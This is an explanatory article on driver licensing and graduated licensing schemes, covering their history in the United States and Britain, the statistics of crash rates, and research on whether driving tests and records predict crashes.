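# Driver Licensing and Graduated Licensing as Control over Who May Drive

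## What a driver's license controls and how its effect is measured

A driver's license is official permission to drive a motor vehicle on public roads. Governments grant it to individuals, usually after a test, and can attach conditions to it or take it away. Licensing is one of the oldest and largest systems for deciding who may operate a dangerous machine. In the United States alone, 239.8 million people held a license in 2024, according to *Young Drivers* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency.

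Much of the research on licensing concerns young drivers, who are overrepresented in crashes. Americans aged 15 to 20 made up 5.2 percent of license holders in 2024 but 12 percent of drivers in crashes that police recorded. Many governments have responded with graduated licensing, which extends driving rights to new drivers in stages: a learner stage of supervised driving, an intermediate stage of driving alone under restrictions, and then a full license.

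It is hard to establish how many lives driver licensing saves, because a license combines several controls that could each work in a different way. The usual ways of counting crashes can also produce conflicting results for the same reform.

### The parts of a license

The simplest part of licensing is a minimum age, which is 17 for cars in Britain and about 16 for driving alone in most American states. An age limit costs very little to run, and it takes no account of ability, so it keeps out careful 15-year-olds as well as reckless ones.

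Applicants also have to prove who they are, since otherwise a banned driver could apply again under another name, or send a more able friend to take the test. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Driver’s License Used to Say Who Can Drive*, the photo, height and eye color on an American license made it useful as proof of identity, and in the 1990s a magnetic stripe let police verify the holder. Some people hold a license mainly as identification and hardly drive, so the number of license holders is not quite the number of drivers.

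Applicants then take tests. A knowledge test, on paper or a computer, covers signs and traffic rules. In a road test, an examiner sits in the car while the applicant drives. Britain adds a hazard perception test, in which candidates watch video clips and respond as soon as they spot a danger developing. Because the road test is a short sample of driving by someone on their best behavior, it can show that an applicant is able to drive well, but not that they will do so on a Saturday night with friends in the car.

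A driver who passes the test may receive a license with conditions. Northern Ireland has just introduced the country's first graduated scheme, as Tom Jervis reported in *Graduated driving licence scheme launched in the UK* (October 2026). New drivers there must display "R" plates for two years, according to nidirect's *Graduated Driver Licensing for newly qualified drivers* (2026), a government information page. For the first six months, drivers under 24 may carry only one passenger aged 14 to 20 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., with exemptions such as immediate family, according to Get Driving Test Ready's *Why Young Drivers Crash More, and the Habits That Cut the Risk* (2026), a guide on a commercial site for learners. They may still drive alone during those hours.

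Each license is tied to a central record of the driver's convictions, crashes and past suspensions. NHTSA tabulated the records of the 4,873 drivers aged 15 to 20 who were in fatal crashes in 2024. In the previous five years, 15.5 percent had a speeding conviction, 13.5 percent had a recorded crash, and 5.8 percent had had their license suspended or revoked, but 63 percent had nothing on record. A licensing agency would have found nothing to act on in most of these drivers' files, partly because new drivers have had little time to build up a record.

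The last part is withdrawal. A suspension takes the license away for a period, and a revocation cancels it. The reason may be bad conduct or unfitness to drive. The British government's *Road Safety Strategy*, from January 2026, promotes roadside eyesight checks by police, with revocation for drivers who fall below the minimum standard. The government also promises to consult on compulsory eyesight tests for drivers over 70. Withdrawal ends the permission to drive but does not disable the car. Of those 4,873 young Americans, 1,030 (about a fifth) did not have a valid license when they crashed.

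### Five ways a license could reduce deaths

The most familiar idea is that licensing screens drivers. The government uses a test or a driving record to identify people likely to cause harm, and refuses them a license. For this to work, test results have to predict crashes. People who barely pass should crash more often than people who pass comfortably. If a government drops its test, the people who get a license only because of the change should crash more often than those who would have passed anyway. The people refused a license must also stay off the road. Since most places let candidates try again, much of what looks like screening may only delay when people start driving.

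A driving test that fails to screen out unsafe drivers could still save lives if people practice to pass it. Its scores would not need to predict crashes, but we would expect more practice before the test and fewer crashes per mile from the first weeks of driving alone, even among people who were never likely to fail.

Delaying licensing can reduce crashes even if nobody drives better. With a higher minimum age or a longer learner stage, fewer 16-year-olds drive alone, and crashes at 16 should fall roughly in line with the number of drivers. The reduction should fade at the age when the delayed drivers start driving alone. After that, crashes could be higher or lower than they would have been without the delay, and only data on older teenagers can show which. Someone who starts at 18 is more mature than a 16-year-old beginner but has less experience than an 18-year-old who began at 16.

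Restrictions on when and with whom novices drive should have the effect that is easiest to see in crash data. If a limit on young passengers at night works, crashes of that kind should fall, while crashes on the way to work at 8 a.m. should barely change. The effect should also weaken once the restriction ends, unless the habit lasts. There are casualties that a passenger limit could prevent. In Great Britain in 2024, passengers of drivers aged 17 to 24 were 21 percent of the people killed or seriously injured in those drivers' collisions, compared with 14 percent in collisions involving other car drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025).

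Finally, the threat of losing a license may deter drivers from committing offenses, and it could affect a driver of 45 as much as one of 17. If the threat works, offenses should fall most among drivers who are one conviction away from a suspension, and the effect should be larger where the police catch more offenders. Deterrence is separate from the effect of taking a dangerous driver off the road, which starts only when the suspension does and depends on the driver obeying it.

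Reforms tend to combine these effects. A law that adds six months to the learner stage both delays driving and gives people more time to practice, so we can't tell from a fall in crashes at 16 alone which of the two caused it.

### Crashes per head, per licensed driver and per mile

Crashes per head is the number of crashes divided by the number of people in an age group, licensed or not. Crashes per licensed driver divides by license holders only. Crashes per mile divides by the distance the group drove, which is one measure of exposure, meaning how much people drive and in what conditions.

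A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Of 1,000 sixteen-year-olds, 600 hold licenses and have 60 crashes in a year. After a reform, 450 hold licenses and have 45 crashes a year. Crashes per sixteen-year-old have fallen by 25 percent, but crashes per license holder are unchanged at one for every ten. Both figures are correct, because crashes fell in proportion to the number of license holders.

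If the new law also restricts night driving, and this cuts the license holders' average driving from 5,000 miles a year to 4,000, the rate per mile goes up.

| Invented figures for 1,000 sixteen-year-olds | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| License holders | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
| Miles driven | 3,000,000 | 1,800,000 | 0.60 |
| Crashes | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| Crashes per 1,000 people | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
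| Crashes per 100 license holders | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Crashes per million miles | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |

A supporter of this law could report a 25 percent improvement, a skeptic no change and an opponent a 25 percent deterioration, all without an error of arithmetic. Simple multiplication connects the three rates:

crashes per head = licenses per head × miles per license holder × crashes per mile

In the example, the three terms on the right change by factors of 0.75, 0.80 and 1.25, which multiply to 0.75. Delaying licensing affects the first term. Restrictions mostly affect the second, though they can also lower the third by removing the most dangerous miles. Better training should affect the third. The formula is a simplification because it assigns every crash to a license holder, when people without licenses also crash.

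Crashes per head is usually the best of the three measures for judging a law's overall effect on public safety, because it reflects the crashes avoided when people don't drive. For the same reason, it is misleading for judging whether a test produces better drivers, and crashes per mile comes closer to measuring that.

Real crash data also rank age groups differently depending on the measure. *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reports 17.0 drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 Americans aged 16 to 19 in 2024, and 19.4 per 100,000 aged 20 to 34. Teenagers have a slightly lower rate per person because many of them do not drive, and those who do cover fewer miles. Per 100 million miles, the teenage rate in 2022 was 7.5, against 5.1 for people aged 20 to 29 and 1.9 for those aged 30 to 59. The rate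 per licensed driver is also highest among the young. NHTSA counted 39.2 drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 license holders aged 15 to 20, and 33.0 among those aged 21 to 24.

Changes in who holds a license can substantially affect these rates. The share of American 16-year-olds with a license fell from nearly 48 percent about three decades ago to 25.6 percent in 2018, according to Smithsonian magazine, which attributes the drop to declining interest in driving. Even if licensed 16-year-olds had kept crashing at the same rate, crashes per 16-year-old would have fallen by almost half.

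The numerator needs the same care. Official figures for the United Kingdom all show young drivers over-represented, but they count different things. In Great Britain in 2024, drivers aged 17 to 24 were 15 percent of the car drivers who died. Collisions involving at least one driver in this age group, whoever was at fault, accounted for 22 percent of deaths in collisions involving cars. In Northern Ireland, where statisticians assign responsibility for collisions, drivers aged 17 to 23 held 8 percent of licenses in 2024 and were responsible for 24 percent of collisions that killed or seriously injured someone, according to NISRA's *Young drivers over-represented in road collision statistics* (2026).

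### Rate ratios, confidence intervals and natural experiments

Studies of licensing usually report their results as a rate ratio, which is the crash rate under a policy divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 0.80 means the rate is 20 percent lower with the policy, and 1.00 means there is no difference. Researchers cannot observe the rate without the policy in the same place at the same time, so they must estimate it, and most disputes about licensing studies are about how they do this.

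As a rough illustration, IIHS figures show that between 1996, when the first American state introduced graduated licensing, and 2024, the number of drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people aged 16 to 19 fell from 40.5 to 17.0, a ratio of 0.42. But cars and roads changed too, and the rate for people aged 20 to 34 fell from 31.0 to 19.4, a ratio of 0.63. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.67, so the teenage rate in 2024 was about a third lower than it would have been if it had fallen in the same proportion as the older group's. The laws should not get credit for all of that difference. Fewer teenagers were getting licenses, for reasons that may have had little to do with the law, and many of the 20-to-34-year-olds of 2024 had learned to drive under graduated licensing.

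Chance also affects these figures. Great Britain's 15 percent for 2024 is based on 73 young drivers killed out of 479, and a count of that size could easily have been 60 or 85 with no change in the underlying danger. Get Driving Test Ready, citing the department's newer factsheet, reports a share of 19 percent for 2025. A single increase like this is weak evidence that anything about young drivers had changed.

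A confidence interval gives a range for this kind of uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of their 95 percent intervals would contain the true value. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2016), in *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents*, used national surveys in which people kept a travel diary for one day. They compared teenagers who lived under graduated licensing with those who did not, using trends among 20-to-24-year-olds to adjust for other changes over time. The ratio for distance driven was 0.79 at age 16, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.98, and 0.80 at age 17, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.03.

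The two estimates are almost identical, but the second interval includes 1.00 because the data are slightly too limited to rule out "no effect" at 17. This is not evidence that the laws had no effect at that age. A confidence interval also covers only chance, not, for instance, differences that already existed between states with graduated licensing and the others, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their survey did not allow them to adjust for state. If their estimate for 16-year-olds is right, it matters for everything measured per person, since a fifth less driving could by itself produce about a fifth fewer crashes.

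The surest way to deal with differences between groups is a randomized experiment, in which chance decides who faces which rule. Governments seldom assign licensing rules at random, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which a rule change or an accident of timing treats similar people differently. Northern Ireland's new scheme may provide one. Researchers could compare people who passed their test shortly before it began with people who passed shortly after, or compare the trend there with the trend in Great Britain, which has no such scheme. The first comparison is weakened because learners who saw the restrictions coming had a reason to hurry, and those who passed in time may have been more confident, or better drivers, than those who did not.

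## How licensing and testing spread, 1893 to the 1950s

Paris began issuing driver's licenses in 1893, and France made a driving test compulsory nationwide in 1899, according to Fone's *Curious Questions*, a magazine history of the British test. In the United States, Chicago acted before any state did. It introduced an 18-question exam for drivers in 1899, Smithsonian magazine reports. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, includes a Chicago driving certificate from 1900 in its online exhibit *Driver Education*.

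Britain and most American states required a license long before they required a test. Britain's 1903 act made licenses compulsory from 1904. Anyone over 17 could get one from the local council for five shillings, and nobody checked whether the applicant could drive. Nearly all drivers could still get a license without a test in 1933, when more than 7,000 people died on British roads. The Pedestrian Association campaigned for stricter regulation. Motoring associations replied that this would infringe drivers' liberties, and that irresponsible pedestrians were as much to blame.

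Parliament voted for a driving test in 1934. It became compulsory on June 1, 1935, but only for people who had applied for a license on or after April 1, 1934. Existing license holders were exempt. About 246,000 people took the test in its first year, and 63 percent passed. The government then suspended testing from September 1939 to November 1946, and in 1947 it gave holders of wartime provisional licenses a year to exchange them for full ones without a test.

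### License first, test later

The best single source for American dates is *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), a federal table also known as DL-230. The earliest license laws in the table are those of Massachusetts and Missouri, from 1903, and the earliest test is Rhode Island's, from 1908. South Dakota was the last state to adopt either, with a license law in 1954 and a test in 1959. The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Licensing* also gives 1954 and 1959 as the end dates. The totals grew as follows, counting Alaska and Hawaii, which were still territories when they adopted licensing.

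| By the end of | States with a license law | States with a driver test |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 10 | 2 |
| 1920 | 15 | 6 |
| 1930 | 23 | 14 |
| 1940 | 45 | 34 |
| 1950 | 49 | 43 |
| 1959 | 50 | 50 |

Ten states introduced licensing and testing in the same year. In half of the states the gap was at least six years, and in nineteen it was at least ten. Missouri did not test drivers until 1952, 49 years after its license law.

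Popular accounts give different dates for early driver licensing, partly because they differ on what counts as licensing drivers. According to The Henry Ford, 12 states and the District of Columbia required licenses in 1910, and none of them had a written or road test. DL-230 lists 10 states by 1910, two of which (Rhode Island and Maryland) had tests, and notes that Massachusetts had tested chauffeurs since 1907. Smithsonian magazine dates the first recognizable driver's license to a 1910 New York law, but that law covered only chauffeurs, and New York did not license all drivers statewide until 1924.

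Other sources contradict some of the dates in the federal table. It gives 1935 for both the license and the test in North Carolina, but according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Driver's Licensing Began*, applicants at first only had to give their word that they were experienced and careful, and exams began in 1948. The table dates Maryland's test to 1910, but in the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Uniform Traffic Laws*, a pamphlet from about 1932 that promoted model state laws, the state's motor vehicle commissioner dated its oral, eye and driving tests to around 1920. For the District of Columbia the table gives 1925, but The Spectator (1925) reported that Washington had rejected 26 percent of applicants in the year to December 1923. Some of the table's dates may mark when a statute mentioned an examination rather than when examiners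 started work, in which case drivers went untested for even longer than the table suggests.

### Identification, revenue and control of chauffeurs

A license without a test could still identify a driver, raise money, and give officials some control over people who drove for a living. In *Right or Privilege?*, a dissertation on licensing in California, Pinski (2022) describes the license there as a business license at first. Professional drivers sometimes wanted licensing. In 1902, horse-carriage drivers in Pasadena proposed a license costing $50 a year, then a large sum, to shut out rivals who worked only in the busy season.

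California passed its first statewide law in 1905 at the request of the state's Automobile Club. It required chauffeurs to register, pay two dollars and wear a badge, so that the public could hold them liable for their driving. The Secretary of State, Charles Curry, interpreted the law as covering owners who drove their own cars, and began returning registrations that did not include the chauffeur's fee. The automobile clubs sent representatives to Sacramento, and Curry soon gave way. According to Pinski, private drivers did not need a license until 1917 or a test until 1925, although DL-230 lists the years as 1913 and 1927.

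Iowa likewise licensed chauffeurs first, in 1919, and other drivers only in 1931, according to *The Administration of the Drivers' License Law in Iowa* (1942). Cars had made identification more important because a motorist might live in a distant county or another state, where the local constable could not easily follow. Baker added in the article *Protecting Our Highways by Licensing Our Drivers* (February 1933) that a license made it almost impossible to avoid paying damages by giving a false name after an accident.

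The revenue motive varied by state. Massachusetts charged two dollars a year, which Baker said covered most of the administration and left something over. California charged only professional drivers for a license until 1947, so revenue can't have been its reason for licensing everyone else before then.

### The model act of 1926

Traffic deaths in the United States almost doubled between 1920 and 1929, to 33,060, according to the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Traffic Accident Statistics* (1930). Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, had convened the conference in 1924. At its second meeting, in 1926, delegates approved a Uniform Vehicle Code made up of four model acts for states to copy. One was the Uniform Operators' and Chauffeurs' License Act, in which an "operator" is an ordinary driver. Stark (1929), in *Licensing Operators and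 Chauffeurs*, went through the act section by section for the conference.

Ten associations helped organize and finance the conference. They included the National Safety Council, a private accident-prevention body, and groups representing carmakers, parts suppliers, motorists, insurers, taxi owners, railways, streetcar companies and business in general. Insurers stood to gain from fewer claims. According to the conference's pamphlet of about 1932, the carmakers' association argued that fear of accidents put off more buyers than a license would. In Pinski's account, motoring groups supported licensing because it put the blame for crashes on a reckless minority and let everyone else drive as before. The conference also wanted the states to control traffic, and uniform state laws were a way to get consistency without federal control.

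The act set a minimum age of 16 for ordinary drivers, 18 for chauffeurs and school bus drivers, and 21 for drivers of taxis and other buses. Stark conceded that any age limit was arbitrary.

A beginner had to get a temporary instruction permit, and could then drive only with a licensed driver in the next seat and nobody else in the car. Applicants aged 16 and 17 also needed the signature of their father or guardian, or of an employer if they had no living parent or guardian. Whoever signed became jointly liable for any damage the young driver caused through negligence, which gave parents a financial reason to consider refusing.

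Examiners were to check that applicants were physically and mentally fit, knew the traffic rules and could drive with reasonable safety. Stark wanted state officers to do this, because local ones might be pressured to pass their neighbors. The act barred habitual drunkards, drug addicts and people who could not understand road signs in English. It left physical disabilities to the commissioner's judgment, since a driver who had lost an arm might make up for it by being more alert.

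People who were already driving could avoid the test. In a state with no previous license law, the department could license anyone old enough who applied within three months and had driven safely there for at least a year. In a state that already issued licenses, it could accept the old license. Stark reasoned that testing experienced drivers would be a hardship, cause "much resentment" and burden the state with a great deal of work. A new law would therefore test hardly anyone who was already driving when it passed. Any safety benefit from testing could grow only as fast as new drivers replaced existing ones.

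The rest of the act concerned control of drivers after licensing. The motor vehicle department would keep an index of licenses, refused applications, suspensions and revocations, and courts would report traffic convictions to it. The department, not the courts, would decide whether to suspend or revoke a license, except that six serious offenses brought automatic revocation. It could suspend a dangerous driver's license immediately and hold the hearing afterward. A suspension could last up to a year, while a revocation lasted at least a year, after which the driver had to apply and take the test again. Driving during a suspension or revocation carried between two days and six months in jail.

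Motorists objected to another fee, and some people feared that a license law would hurt car sales. Rural families objected to the age limit because their children drove to school. The conference suggested accommodating them with a lower age limit or a junior license, valid only in the daytime and within a limited area. Barber (1928), the conference's director, told a Michigan audience in *Shall We Go All the Way?* that there was opposition to the test itself in the Middle West, where many people preferred to register all drivers and suspend the bad ones. Barber compared this approach to locking the barn after the horse is stolen.

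Opinion could move slowly, as it did in Iowa, where license bills failed in 1921, 1923, 1927 and 1929. The 1927 bill copied the model act almost word for word. A law passed in 1931, by 81 votes to 16 in the lower house. It set the minimum age at 15, let 14-year-olds drive to school, and allowed the department to waive the test for three months. Another 21 states passed their first license laws between 1931 and 1939. In 1939, 87 percent of respondents to a Gallup poll favored strict driver tests with regular physical and mental examinations.

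### Did states with tests have safer roads?

Stark wrote that there could "no longer be doubt" about the value of licensing with a test, because about eleven states had such laws and practically all of them had better accident records than the average. The count is about right, since DL-230 lists twelve states with tests by the end of 1928, excluding Hawaii. Stark referred readers to a companion pamphlet, *What Can We Expect of Drivers' License Laws*, for the accident figures.

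The National Safety Council produced the numbers that campaigners quoted most. Its study of 1916 to 1926, summarized by Barber, found that deaths in seven states with tests were between 4 and 31 percent lower than expected. Baker, an engineer at the council, later extended the comparison to 1931 and put the overall reduction at 31 percent. The council estimated expected deaths by assuming that deaths in the license states would have grown from their pre-law level at the same rate as in the other states.

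According to the conference's regional figures, car deaths between 1920 and 1928 multiplied by 1.91 in the North Atlantic states, most of which tested drivers by 1928. They multiplied by 2.61 in the Middle West, where no state had a mandatory test. The ratio is 0.73, so the North Atlantic states had 27 percent fewer deaths in 1928 than if their deaths had grown at the Midwestern rate. The last column below divides the growth in deaths by the growth in registered cars.

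| Region | Licensing in the late 1920s | Deaths, 1920–1928 | Registered cars | Deaths per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | Mostly license and test | +91% | +192% | −35% |
| Pacific | Test in California only | +142% | +184% | −15% |
| Mountain | Mostly chauffeurs or nobody | +117% | +119% | −1% |
| Middle West | Three states license all drivers, none with a mandatory test | +161% | +146% | +6% |
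| South | Chauffeurs or nobody | +286% | +224% | +19% |

The conference's statisticians called this order "important evidence", but their report also contains state figures that undermine the simplest version of the claim. In 1928 Iowa had the fewest deaths per registered car, though it did not yet license ordinary drivers. Delaware, which had tested new drivers since 1924 according to DL-230, tied with Georgia for the worst rate, nearly four times Iowa's.

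Comparing growth is better than comparing levels because it removes differences between states that stay the same from year to year, though not differences that change. In 1929 about 55 percent of motor vehicle deaths came from collisions with pedestrians, so a region's trend depended on its sidewalks, its signals and how used people were to traffic, as well as on its drivers. People in the Northeast had lived with heavy traffic longest. In the South, the number of cars more than tripled in eight years, which must have put many beginners on the road. Reporting was also uneven. The council had Census Bureau death figures for only 32 states, and the regional averages leave out states without data.

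The dates allow a rough check of whether testing explains the North Atlantic region's advantage. New York and Pennsylvania, which accounted for more than half of the region's deaths in 1929, did not test drivers until 1924. If testing explains the advantage, the region should have gained much less on the Middle West before 1924 than afterward. But it gained about 20 percent in deaths per car between 1920 and 1924, and about 23 percent between 1924 and 1928. In deaths alone, it gained 10 percent in the first period and 19 percent in the second, which fits the campaigners' case much better. Neither result deserves much weight, because the answer depends on whether deaths are counted per car.

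The council's choice of states is also hard to reconcile with the dates in DL-230. Its seven were California, Connecticut, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania. In DL-230, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey had tests before the council's data begin in 1916, so the data would include no deaths from before those tests. California's test would have started in 1927, after the data end. The council may have counted from some other date, such as the creation of a central department, but then it was not measuring the effect of introducing a test. DL-230 also lists tests by 1926 in Delaware, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Vermont, which are not among the seven.

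Even a real difference between the groups would not have been evidence for the test in particular, because the license states also tended to have central motor vehicle departments, better records and more suspensions. Massachusetts revoked 11,613 licenses in the year to December 1923, according to The Spectator. Baker reported that by the early 1930s the state's suspensions and revocations outnumbered its fatal and injury accidents. The newspaper item *Drivers Obey Licensing Laws* reported that Sidney Williams, the council's director of public safety, considered fear of losing the license one of the best restraints on reckless driving. His view supports withdrawing licenses, and it could be correct even if the test had no effect.

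The failure rates also make it unlikely that screening explains a 31 percent reduction in deaths. About a quarter of applicants failed at first, but only about 3 percent never passed, according to the conference. Removing 3 percent of drivers would prevent 31 percent of deaths only if those drivers were 14 to 15 times as dangerous as the rest, and that assumes every driver had taken the test, when most had been exempt. Testing would also have had some effect by deterring people who expected to fail and by leading candidates to practice before a second attempt. Barber and Stark both counted this practice as a benefit, but neither had data on whether it reduced crashes.

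Iowa's record after 1931 is no more conclusive. Deaths there fell by 7 percent between 1930 and 1935, but gasoline consumption fell by 21 percent, according to *The Administration of the Drivers' License Law in Iowa*. Deaths per gallon therefore rose by about 18 percent in the years around the new law. The Depression and faster cars could explain the rise, and most of Iowa's drivers had never taken the test.

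Williams himself later gave a lower figure. Time (1937) reported his estimate that 3,000 people would have been saved in 1936 if every state had had a rigid license law. That was about 8 percent of the year's 37,800 deaths, although the estimate excluded any deaths that existing laws were already preventing.

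## Whether tests and driving records identify dangerous drivers

The campaigners of the 1920s hoped to screen out dangerous drivers, but it is hard to tell from a test score or a record of past offenses who will crash, mainly because crashes are rare. In a Californian sample from the 1960s, the average driver had one crash on the state's records about every 12 years, so even a bad driver usually gets through a year without one. Whether a careless moment ends in a collision also depends partly on luck. Ordinary drivers greatly outnumber bad ones and together have most of the crashes.

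### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose 10,000 people apply for licenses. One in ten is a high-risk driver, and the high-risk group has 15 crashes per 100 drivers each year, three times the rate of the other applicants. A test fails 80 percent of the high-risk applicants and 20 percent of the rest, and for the moment nobody can retake it.

| Invented figures for 10,000 applicants | High-risk | Everyone else | Total |
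|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes a year if all of them drove | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Applicants who fail | 800 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| Crashes a year that their exclusion prevents | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| Crashes a year that remain | 30 | 360 | 390 |

The test prevents 210 crashes a year, a 35 percent reduction, but it denies a license to 2,600 people, more than a quarter of applicants, and 69 percent of them are ordinary drivers. About 12 people go without a license for each crash prevented in a year. Refusing 2,600 applicants at random would prevent 156 crashes just by reducing the number of drivers, so only 54 of the 210 are due to the test's ability to identify dangerous drivers.

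Allowing retakes means the test excludes far fewer lower-risk applicants, but it also prevents fewer crashes. If each applicant's chance of passing stays the same at every attempt, 512 high-risk applicants and 72 others will still have no license after three tries. Excluding them prevents only about 80 crashes a year. After ten tries, 107 high-risk applicants and almost nobody else remain excluded, and crashes fall by less than 3 percent. Most people practice between attempts, which weakens the screening further but may make them better drivers.

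Researchers often summarize how well a test predicts crashes with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 when the relationship is perfect. In this example, a test that picked out exactly the 1,000 high-risk people would have a correlation of only 0.13 with crashes in the following year, because most of those people would not crash that year. The imperfect test would have a correlation of 0.05. Leon Goldstein made a similar point about smoking in the Transportation Research Board's *Future Role of Driver Licensing in Highway Safety* (1974). In 14 studies, the correlation between smoking and lung cancer was below 0.01, although smokers got the disease up to 39 times as often as nonsmokers. A tiny correlation is therefore weak evidence that a test is useless, but it does mean that the result is a poor predictor of whether any one applicant will crash.

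### Removing drivers who have already crashed

An alternative is to wait for people to crash and then take their licenses away. Advocates of this policy often quoted figures such as "15 percent of drivers cause half of all accidents." Ferreira (1971), in *The Effect of Removing Accident Repeaters From the Road*, pointed out that such figures depend heavily on the length of the period over which accidents are counted. For example, fewer than 1 percent of drivers have all the accidents in any single week.

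Ferreira used six years of state records for 7,842 Californians, whom researchers had recruited as they waited in line to renew their licenses. These drivers had 3,877 recorded accidents. Two-thirds of them had none, while 836, or 11 percent, had two or more and accounted for 52 percent of the accidents. Many of the 836 were probably just unlucky. If every driver had faced the same risk, chance alone would have given about 694 drivers two or more accidents, and they would have had 39 percent of the total. Chance does not explain the whole pattern, however, because 241 drivers had at least three accidents and equal risk would have produced only about 110.

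Under the hypothetical program, drivers would have lost their licenses if their records had reached a cutoff at the annual year-end review. To keep bad luck from inflating the estimate, Ferreira counted only the accidents these drivers had after that point.

| Cutoff for losing the license | Share of drivers removed by the start of year 6 | Their share of accidents in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One accident | 30.4% | 45.0% |
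| Two accidents | 8.4% | 16.7% |
| Two accidents in one calendar year of the program | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Three accidents | 2.2% | 6.8% |

Drivers who had already had two accidents went on to crash about twice as often as the average driver. Their crash rate is not high enough that taking them off the road would solve the crash problem.

About three-quarters of accidents involved more than one vehicle, and removing a driver who was not at fault might not have prevented the collision. When Ferreira made the most favorable assumption, that repeaters were to blame for all of their accidents, the estimated reduction in the fifth year under the two-accident rule rose from 11 to 18 percent, with 6 percent of drivers removed. But up to 68 percent of Californians with revoked licenses kept driving, so Ferreira suggested roughly halving the estimate unless enforcement improved. Preventing half of all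 accidents would have meant removing at least one driver in three.

The sample had no drivers who died or had their licenses revoked during the six years, so some of the worst drivers were missing. It is unclear how long a correct judgment about a driver stays correct. *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents* (1990) reports tests of whether drivers' relative accident rates stay stable over time. The Californian data were consistent with stability, but a larger set from North Carolina was not.

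### Predicting crashes from convictions

Traffic convictions are more common than accidents and depend less on what other drivers do, so they may contain more information about the driver. In *The 1964 California Driver Record Study*, Coppin, McBride and Peck (1967; journal version Peck, McBride and Coppin, 1971) tried to predict accidents in 1963 from the 1961 and 1962 records of a random sample of 225,000 drivers. The best single predictor was the number of one-point convictions, which California gives for ordinary moving violations. Adding age and sex made the predictions slightly more accurate. They concluded that some people are more liable to accidents than others, but that these people account for a relatively small share of all accidents.

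Ferreira quotes a calculation for about 42,000 men in which the correlation between predicted and actual accidents was 0.12. The 6.4 percent of men with the highest predicted risk had 13 percent of the next year's accidents, about twice their share of the group. Three decades later, California DMV (1999) tested 17 statistical models on some 140,000 records and found that prior citations, prior accidents and youth were all associated with more accidents later.

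Questionnaires on matters such as occupation and mileage doubled the accuracy of the 1967 predictions for a small subsample. Part of that gain presumably came from identifying people who drive a lot. They can be expected to crash more often, but high mileage is hardly a reason to revoke a license. Some insurance companies cited the study in support of lower premiums for good drivers. A prediction this weak is more useful to an insurer, which can spread a small difference in risk over thousands of premiums, than to a licensing agency, which has to decide whether each person may drive.

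### Knowledge tests and road tests

The early research on test scores is inconsistent. *Identification of Driver Licensing Research Requirements* (Gilbert, Waller and Li, 1980) reviewed it for the American government. Conley and Smiley compared knowledge-test errors with four years of violations for over 22,000 drivers and found few significant relationships. Wallace and Crancer found none for 235 drivers, although ten of their 40 individual questions were linked to driving records. For five of those ten, a correct answer went with a worse record. Dreyer followed 8,905 Californian applicants for a year and found that better scores went with better records in eight of twelve comparisons.

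The strongest result came from North Carolina, where Creech and Grandy wrote their questions according to the principles of test design and gave them to everyone who renewed a license in one week. After allowing for mileage, people who scored below the median had 62 percent more crashes than the rest. However, the crashes had occurred in the four years before the test, and the researchers considered the relationship too weak to predict individual records.

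For road tests, Dreyer found a significant link in only one of twelve comparisons, and Wallace and Crancer again found none. But Waller and Goo found that drivers with the lowest passing scores had higher crash rates.

One reason for such weak results is that road test results are not very consistent. In *Driving Tests*, Baughan and Sexton (2001) persuaded 366 British candidates to take a second test within a few days of the first, before they knew their first result. Only 64 percent got the same result both times. Given the pass rates, 52 percent would have done so even if the two results were unrelated.

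The examiners were probably not at fault, since two examiners in the same car nearly always agree. Baughan and Sexton blamed candidates who were only just good enough to pass on a good day. They illustrated this with a simple model in which one serious fault means failure and faults occur at random around each candidate's own average. If that average is λ faults per test, then:

chance of passing = p = e^(−λ)

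chance of the same result twice = p² + (1 − p)²

A candidate who averages one serious fault per test passes 37 percent of the time, and two tests of the same candidate give the same result 53 percent of the time. A candidate who averages four passes only 2 percent of the time, and the two results match 96 percent of the time. A road test can therefore give nearly random results for borderline candidates and still very reliably fail people who are far from ready.

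Baughan and Sexton also matched the test records of 29,559 newly licensed drivers to the accidents those drivers reported from their first six months of driving. Minor faults were unrelated to accidents among men and only weakly related among women. But people with many faults also drove less, especially after dark. Among drivers of the same age who had the same mileage and did the same amount of night driving, those with more faults did have more accidents. The faults reflected ability, but drivers with many faults had fewer chances to crash, so refusing them a license would have prevented fewer accidents than their ability alone would suggest.

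Gilbert and colleagues describe a similar pattern among drivers with restricted side vision, who did not have significantly worse driving records overall and reported driving fewer miles.

Particular kinds of fault may be more informative than the total number of faults. *Cohort Study of Learner and Novice Drivers* (Maycock and Forsyth, 1997) covered about 29,500 people who took the British driving test in 1988 and 1989. Errors of awareness and anticipation in particular seemed to be associated with accidents in the first three years of driving.

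The best recent evidence comes from Ohio, where Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, linked licensing and police records for 136,643 people under 25 who first took the road test in 2018. Each failed attempt before licensing was associated with 8 percent more crashes in the first year (confidence interval 5 to 12 percent). This estimate adjusts for age, time with a learner's permit, and neighborhood income and education, but not for mileage. If drivers with no failures had 140 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year, those who failed twice would have about 163, and most of them would still have no crash. The score on the test drivers finally passed was even more weakly associated with crashes, with a difference of under 1 percent per point over the year.

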